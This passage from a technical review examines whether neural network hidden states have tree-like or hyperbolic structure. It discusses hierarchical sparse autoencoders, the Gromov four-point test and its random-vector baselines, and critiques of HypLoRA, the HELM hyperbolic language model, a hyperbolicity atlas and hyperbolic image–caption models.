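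The autoencoder in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) finds the feature that best matches the hidden state, subtracts its contribution and repeats the search on what remains. The remainder is always perpendicular to the feature just chosen, so this procedure favours features at right angles across levels, which is the arrangement Park and colleagues' theory predicts for successive steps down a hierarchy. On an artificial tree of 20 concepts, the autoencoder recovered the relations both between levels and among siblings, unless the siblings were very similar. Because its design favours right angles, finding them among its features would be weak evidence that the model being studied uses them.

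It also did less well on a language model. In GPT-2 small, it reconstructed hidden states best but suffered more from absorption than an ordinary autoencoder (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026, *Tree SAE*). Researchers often call one feature the parent of another if it is active whenever the other is, but Cao and colleagues showed that this can happen by accident. A feature for times such as "today" and "morning" counted as the parent of one for "Republican" and "Democrat" because it was weakly active on those words too. They therefore also require both features' vectors to point in a direction similar to the one that a separate linear readout estimates for the child's concept.

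Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, give each general feature its own small autoencoder for more specific ones. A specific feature can be active only if its parent is, and each parent can have only one active child. On layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, this design reconstructed hidden states better than an ordinary autoencoder and had less absorption in the spelling test. One general feature responded to marriage, and its child features responded to divorce and engagement. Because the design imposes the two levels, such examples show that a hierarchy usefully describes the hidden states, but they don't show that the model organizes them this way.

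The design also limits how siblings can be arranged. Each parent has either 16 children in a four-dimensional subspace or 64 in an eight-dimensional one. The children can't form a regular simplex, with every pair equally far apart, because that would take 15 or 63 dimensions. But the design doesn't force the children's subspace to be perpendicular to the parent's vector, so measuring the angle between them, and comparing it with the angle for randomly paired parents and subspaces, would test in the middle layers what Park and colleagues claimed for the output layer.

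## Tree-likeness measured in hidden states

Most of the studies so far looked for a known hierarchy in a network's vectors. A different test checks only whether the distances between the vectors could come from some tree, without specifying which one. Researchers have taken low values on this test as a reason to fine-tune language models in hyperbolic space. But random vectors in high dimensions also get low values, and the largest collection of these measurements contains numbers that its formula can't produce.

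### The four-point test

Four points can form two pairs in three different ways. For each way, we add up the distances within the two pairs. In a tree, the two largest of the three sums are always equal. For the leaves of the seven-node tree, the sums are:

- flower–tree and bird–fish: 2 + 2 = 4
- flower–bird and tree–fish: 4 + 4 = 8
- flower–fish and tree–bird: 4 + 4 = 8

The two larger sums agree because both count the path between the branches twice, while the smallest sum leaves it out.

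Mikhail Gromov's δ is half the difference between the two largest sums, so it is 0 here. Researchers usually divide δ by the largest distance, so that rescaling the vectors doesn't change the result. The corners of a square with sides of length 1 have the sums 2, 2 and 2√2, which gives δ = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414. Dividing by the diagonal gives 0.293.

The ratio of δ to the largest distance is at most 0.5. Let p and q be the two distances in the largest sum, with p at least as long as q, and let s be the second-largest sum. A detour between the ends of p through either of the other two points is at least as long as p. The two detours together use the four remaining distances, which add up to at most 2s, so s ≥ p. The difference p + q − s is then at most q, and δ, which is half that difference, is at most half the largest distance. A loop of four nodes reaches this limit, since its neighbours are 1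 apart and its opposite nodes are 2 apart.

Flat space can't reproduce the distances in such a loop exactly, so the maximum score there is lower. The product pq is at most the sum of the corresponding products for the other two ways of pairing the points (Ptolemy's inequality). Each of those products is at most (s/2)², so s ≥ √(2pq). Since s ≥ p as well, the ratio is largest when p and q both equal the largest distance, as in the square. Four points in flat space therefore never score above 0.293, in any number of dimensions.

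### Random vectors score close to zero

If four points are all equally far apart, the three sums are equal and δ is 0. Such points have the same distances as the leaves of a star, which is a tree with no intermediate categories, so a score of 0 doesn't require a hierarchy with several levels. Points along a straight line also score 0.

Random vectors of equal length are nearly equidistant in high dimensions. For four such vectors in d dimensions, a short calculation gives a typical ratio of about 0.3/√d, which is about 0.005 at Llama 3 8B's width of 4,096 dimensions.

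The test doesn't measure how well vectors preserve a particular tree, and an exact embedding can score worse than random vectors. In the exact embedding of "The cat often chases mice", distances are the square roots of tree distances. The words "The", "cat", "chases" and "mice" form a path in the tree, and their vectors have a ratio of 0.028, about six times the value for random vectors. Conversely, placing "plant" at the centre of an equilateral triangle formed by its neighbours gives a ratio of exactly 0, even though this distorts the tree distances by a factor of 1.155.

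A single outlier can also lower the score. Suppose one vector is ten times as far from the others as any of them are from one another. In every group of four, the shorter distance q in the largest sum is then between two of the other vectors, so the ratio can't exceed 0.05. This can happen in practice because language models often give the first token of a text a much longer hidden state than the rest. A low score is informative only when compared with the score for random vectors of the same number, dimension and lengths.

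### Hyperbolic fine-tuning

Yang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperbolic Fine-tuning for Large Language Models*, applied the test to the input vectors of the tokens in arithmetic and commonsense questions. They divide 2δ by the largest distance, so their values can be at most 1 in general and at most 0.586 in flat space. The averages over prompts were between 0.06 and 0.12, which they interpret as a strongly tree-like structure.

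For comparison, they measured a sphere, a tree and several other graphs, but not random high-dimensional vectors. For each space, they sampled 1,000 groups of four points and took the largest δ. By a rough calculation, the same procedure would give about 0.04 for random vectors of equal length in 4,096 dimensions. By this measure, vectors without hierarchy look at least as tree-like as the real tokens.

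Yang and colleagues also checked that the test responds to real structure by embedding graphs in flat space with a small neural network. The more tree-like graphs tended to give lower scores, but this doesn't rule out other causes of low scores.

Their second argument concerns word frequency. In LLaMA3, the vectors for common tokens such as "to" and "in" have lengths of 0.3 to 0.4, those for "animals" and "fruit" 0.5 to 0.6, and those for "dog" and "apple" 0.6 to 0.7. This resembles a hierarchy with general concepts near the centre, but ordering words by frequency is different from ordering them by generality, even if the two agree for some words. "To" is common but isn't a category that contains "apple", and "entity", the root of WordNet's nouns, is rarer in ordinary text than "dog". The researchers caution that the link between frequency and length is only a correlation. The survey *Hyperbolic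 Large Language Models* (2025) nevertheless treats the pattern as a sign of a hidden tree and a reason to fine-tune in hyperbolic space.

The fine-tuning method, HypLoRA, modifies the common technique LoRA. LoRA leaves a model's weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product BA of two small trained matrices, so the output for a vector x becomes Wx + BAx. HypLoRA first moves x into hyperbolic space. It then applies A and then B to the hyperboloid coordinates other than x₀, recomputes x₀, and moves the result back.

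We can work out what this changes. If the curvature is −1/K, HypLoRA adds a vector in the same direction as BAx, but with the length

√K · arsinh( sinh(|x|/√K) · |BAx|/|x| ).

For short vectors, this is approximately the ordinary LoRA update multiplied by

1 + (|x|² − |BAx|²)/(6K).

Yang and colleagues derive a similar factor without the |BAx|² term. With the same matrices, the hyperbolic step therefore changes only the size of the update, by an amount that depends on the lengths of the vectors. The table shows average percentage accuracy on four sets of arithmetic problems, with the same number of trained parameters.

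| Model | LoRA | HypLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 43.7 | 44.4 |
| LLaMA-13B | 51.0 | 51.5 |
| Gemma-7B | 68.6 | 71.2 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 71.9 | 74.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 73.7 | 77.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.8 | 88.3 |

Some of these gains are large, but they don't show that the tokens form a tree. A flat adapter with some other length-dependent factor might do as well, but the comparison doesn't include one. HypLoRA also has a curvature setting, K, that plain LoRA lacks. On Gemma3-4B, starting from K = 1 instead of K = 0.5 lowered the average from 77.8% to 75.8%, a drop about half the size of HypLoRA's gain over LoRA. For some models, the better starting K differed between tasks.

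The researchers also tested the last hidden layer of two Gemma models on five datasets. The layer's scores were between 0.16 and 0.31 before fine-tuning, and HypLoRA lowered them in eight of ten cases. The researchers take this as evidence that the method strengthens the hierarchy. But scores also fall when the distances between vectors become more equal, so this result has to be compared with the random baseline too.

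### An atlas of impossible values

In *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) extended the test to every layer of ten open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Their prompts covered mathematics, programming, pronouns and common misconceptions. For each prompt and layer, they sampled 2,000 groups of four hidden states, which gave 818,904 measurements in total.

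They report that the middle layers are far from tree-like and that the last layers are more tree-like. In Qwen2.5-7B, the median is 0.995 or 0.996 in the middle layers and between 0.549 and 0.676 in the last layer, depending on the type of prompt. They also report that model size has little effect, and that training on code makes programming prompts more tree-like.

These numbers can't be correct. The paper defines the score as half the difference between the two largest sums, divided by the largest distance, and it uses Euclidean distances between the hidden states. By that definition no score can exceed 0.293, but every median in the paper's tables does. The middle-layer values even exceed 0.5, the limit for any metric.

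A missing factor of two wouldn't explain the discrepancy, since doubling the score raises the flat limit only to 0.586. The text describes many middle-layer values as "bounded near 1", which suggests that the program computed a quantity with a different maximum. We don't know what that quantity is, so we can't assume that a lower value means a more tree-like arrangement. The comparisons between layers, models and types of prompt are therefore as unreliable as the individual values.

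Corrected values would still need a baseline. The *Atlas* mentions a control with randomly initialized weights for one architecture and two types of prompt, but gives no numbers. Such a control would show whether training changes the score. Researchers would also have to test random vectors with matching lengths to find out whether a low score indicates more than near-equal distances.

### A language model built in hyperbolic space

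If curvature helps a network, a model that uses it throughout should do better than a flat one of the same size. *HELM* (He, Anand and colleagues, 2025) compares the two in models with up to a billion parameters. Part of the motivation was another measure of curvature, computed on graphs that link each token's vector to its nearest neighbours. Most values were negative, as they would be in a tree. But a sparse random graph also has mostly negative values, because it has few short loops, and the paper doesn't report the same measurement for random vectors.

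HELM stores each token's vector in hyperboloid coordinates. Its linear layers are ordinary linear maps that also receive x₀, the coordinate that grows with a vector's length, and then recompute it for the result. Its attention score is, up to a constant and a scale factor,

x·y − x₀y₀,

the same expression that an ordinary attention head could compute from such coordinates. Compared with standard attention, the only new part is x₀y₀, which lowers the score for pairs of long vectors.

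One version of the model, HELM-MiCE, divides some layers into parts called experts. Each token passes through one expert that all tokens share and two others chosen for that token. The experts that are not shared have different curvatures, from −0.1 to −2.0. In another version, HELM-D, all tokens pass through the same weights.

For each size, the researchers trained a flat model with the same dimensions and training procedure on the same data, about 5 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent on five multiple-choice tests.

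| Type and number of parameters | Flat | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| Without experts, 115 million | 23.3 | 24.0 |
| With experts, 120 million | 22.8 | 24.2 |
| With experts, 1 billion | 23.9 | 24.9 |

None of the models clearly does better than guessing, although He and colleagues describe these gains as consistent evidence of better reasoning. Guessing would average 24%, because one test has five options per question and the others have four. The best hyperbolic model scores 0.9 points above that, and the weakest flat model scores 1.2 points below it.

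The paper gives no error bars. If the five test sets are their usual sizes and the two models' errors are independent, the difference between the models would have a standard error of about 0.75 points. The gains of 0.7, 1.4 and 1.0 points are therefore all smaller than two standard errors, even before allowing for variation between training runs.

The billion-parameter model gained 2.3 points on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with over 14,000 questions. Sampling error wouldn't explain a gain that large. But the correct letters aren't equally common, so a model that always chose the same letter would score between about 23% and 27%, depending on the letter. Both models are within that range, at 23.6% and 25.9%, so the gain could come from a change in which letter the model prefers.

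The researchers also trained a version of the 120-million-parameter model in which all the experts had the same curvature. It averaged 23.7%, compared with 24.2% for the model with different curvatures. This difference is too small to show that varying the curvature helps.

The billion-parameter hyperbolic model also took longer to train, about 72 hours compared with about 40 for the flat one on the same machine. In the same time, the flat model could have trained on 1.8 times as much text. He and colleagues acknowledge that limited computing power restricted them to a small dataset, and they suggest studying the models at larger scales. At the scale they tested, next-word prediction on unseen text would be a more sensitive measure than examination questions, since small models improve at it long before they can answer such questions.

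### An audit of models for images and captions

Hyperbolic models that match images with captions have been trained and tested more extensively. Kim and colleagues, who found the nearly flat geometry described earlier, audited released models from the MERU, HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP families. They also trained new versions on 13.1 million image–text pairs, using three random seeds for each medium-sized model.

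Curvature alone doesn't determine how strongly the geometry differs from flat space. If the curvature is −c and ρ is the length of a point's coordinates without x₀, the relevant quantity is

u = √c · ρ.

Halving ρ and quadrupling c does not change the shape of a model's arrangement. The local stretch relative to flat space is u/arsinh(u), which equals 1.10, a 10% stretch, at u = 0.84. The largest u in any audited model is 0.37, which gives the maximum stretch of 2.2% mentioned earlier.

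In the original code, c can't fall below 0.1. To test whether this limit keeps the models nearly flat, Kim and colleagues lowered it to 0.001 and trained again. In the medium-sized HyCoCLIP, c fell to 0.009, but the vectors became about three times as long, so u fell only from 0.202 to 0.195. In MERU, u fell from 0.297 to 0.178. The new runs used 32-bit arithmetic for the hyperbolic operations, which can represent points much further out, so the limits of 16-bit numbers can't explain why these models stayed near the centre.

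The audit also found a shortcut in the training objective. The models use entailment cones, like those of Ganea and colleagues, to express that a caption is more general than an image. The half-angle ψ of a cone satisfies

sin ψ = 0.2/u

as long as u is above 0.2. At or below 0.2, the cone opens to 90 degrees on each side, the maximum, and most matching images lie inside it without the model having to learn any finer order. Lowering c makes u smaller and the cones wider, which reduces the penalty. In six training runs, the cone penalty pushed c downwards at every step until c reached its limit. Without this penalty c still fell to the limit, but about 2,700 steps later, so the cones speed up the collapse but aren't its only cause.

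Kim and colleagues then tested whether general concepts lie closer to the centre than specific ones, as the models' designers intended. They compared 100 image classes with their broader categories, counted how often the specific concept had the longer vector, and repeated the count with classes and categories matched at random. None of the released models differed clearly from the random matches, and the largest gap was about 5 percentage points. But the test had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 13.5 points, so it could easily have missed smaller ones.

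The angles between vectors were more informative. Their correlation with WordNet distances was between 0.46 and 0.49 in the medium-sized hyperbolic models, compared with 0.37 in a flat one. Adding the difference in length barely improved the prediction. In another test, HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP were much better than the flat model at finding images for broad categories, but MERU, which is also hyperbolic, was not. HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP also train on captions for parts of images, so the improvement may come from that extra data.

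The audit doesn't show that the models lack a hierarchy. In MERU, vectors for specific concepts were slightly longer than those for general ones within the same branch. Along paths from specific to general concepts, all four models in the main test gave a partly correct order when the choice was limited to the right branch, but none did so reliably across the whole hierarchy. The results apply only to these training methods, and Kim and colleagues don't rule out that other hyperbolic models use their curvature more.

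### Separating curvature from its side effects

Kim and colleagues propose that any claim of a hyperbolic hierarchy should come with five measurements: how far the points lie from the origin, how many cones are fully open, how often pairs violate the cones in each direction, how much better true pairs are ordered than random ones, and how much length contributes beyond angle. The first is the easiest to check. In the released medium-sized MERU and HyCoCLIP models, hyperbolic and flat distances differ by at most 0.26% for 95% of pairs, so swapping one for the other could hardly affect the results.

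Finding points far from the centre wouldn't be enough to show that curvature helps. HypLoRA and HELM both give the network extra functions of vector length, which could help for reasons unrelated to trees. Better controls would be a LoRA adapter with a different length-dependent factor and a flat language model whose layers also receive the length of each vector. If the hyperbolic versions still did better, the particular form of the length term would matter, not just its presence.

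Another test would be to vary the curvature while preventing the vectors' lengths from adjusting to cancel the change, as they did in HyCoCLIP. If curvature helps by making room for a hierarchy, performance should improve as u grows, especially on tasks that depend on deep hierarchies.

Embedding theory also predicts that hyperbolic space's advantage should shrink as the dimension grows. For WordNet's nouns, hyperbolic space was far better than flat space in 5 to 20 dimensions, but flat space had caught up by 50. HELM's attention heads have 64 dimensions each, so the theory gives little reason to expect the extra room in hyperbolic space to help there. Researchers could test this by training hyperbolic and flat models with 8, 16, 32 and 64 dimensions per head. If the advantage shrank as the dimension grew, that would support curvature as the explanation. A constant advantage would point to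 the length terms or to differences in training.
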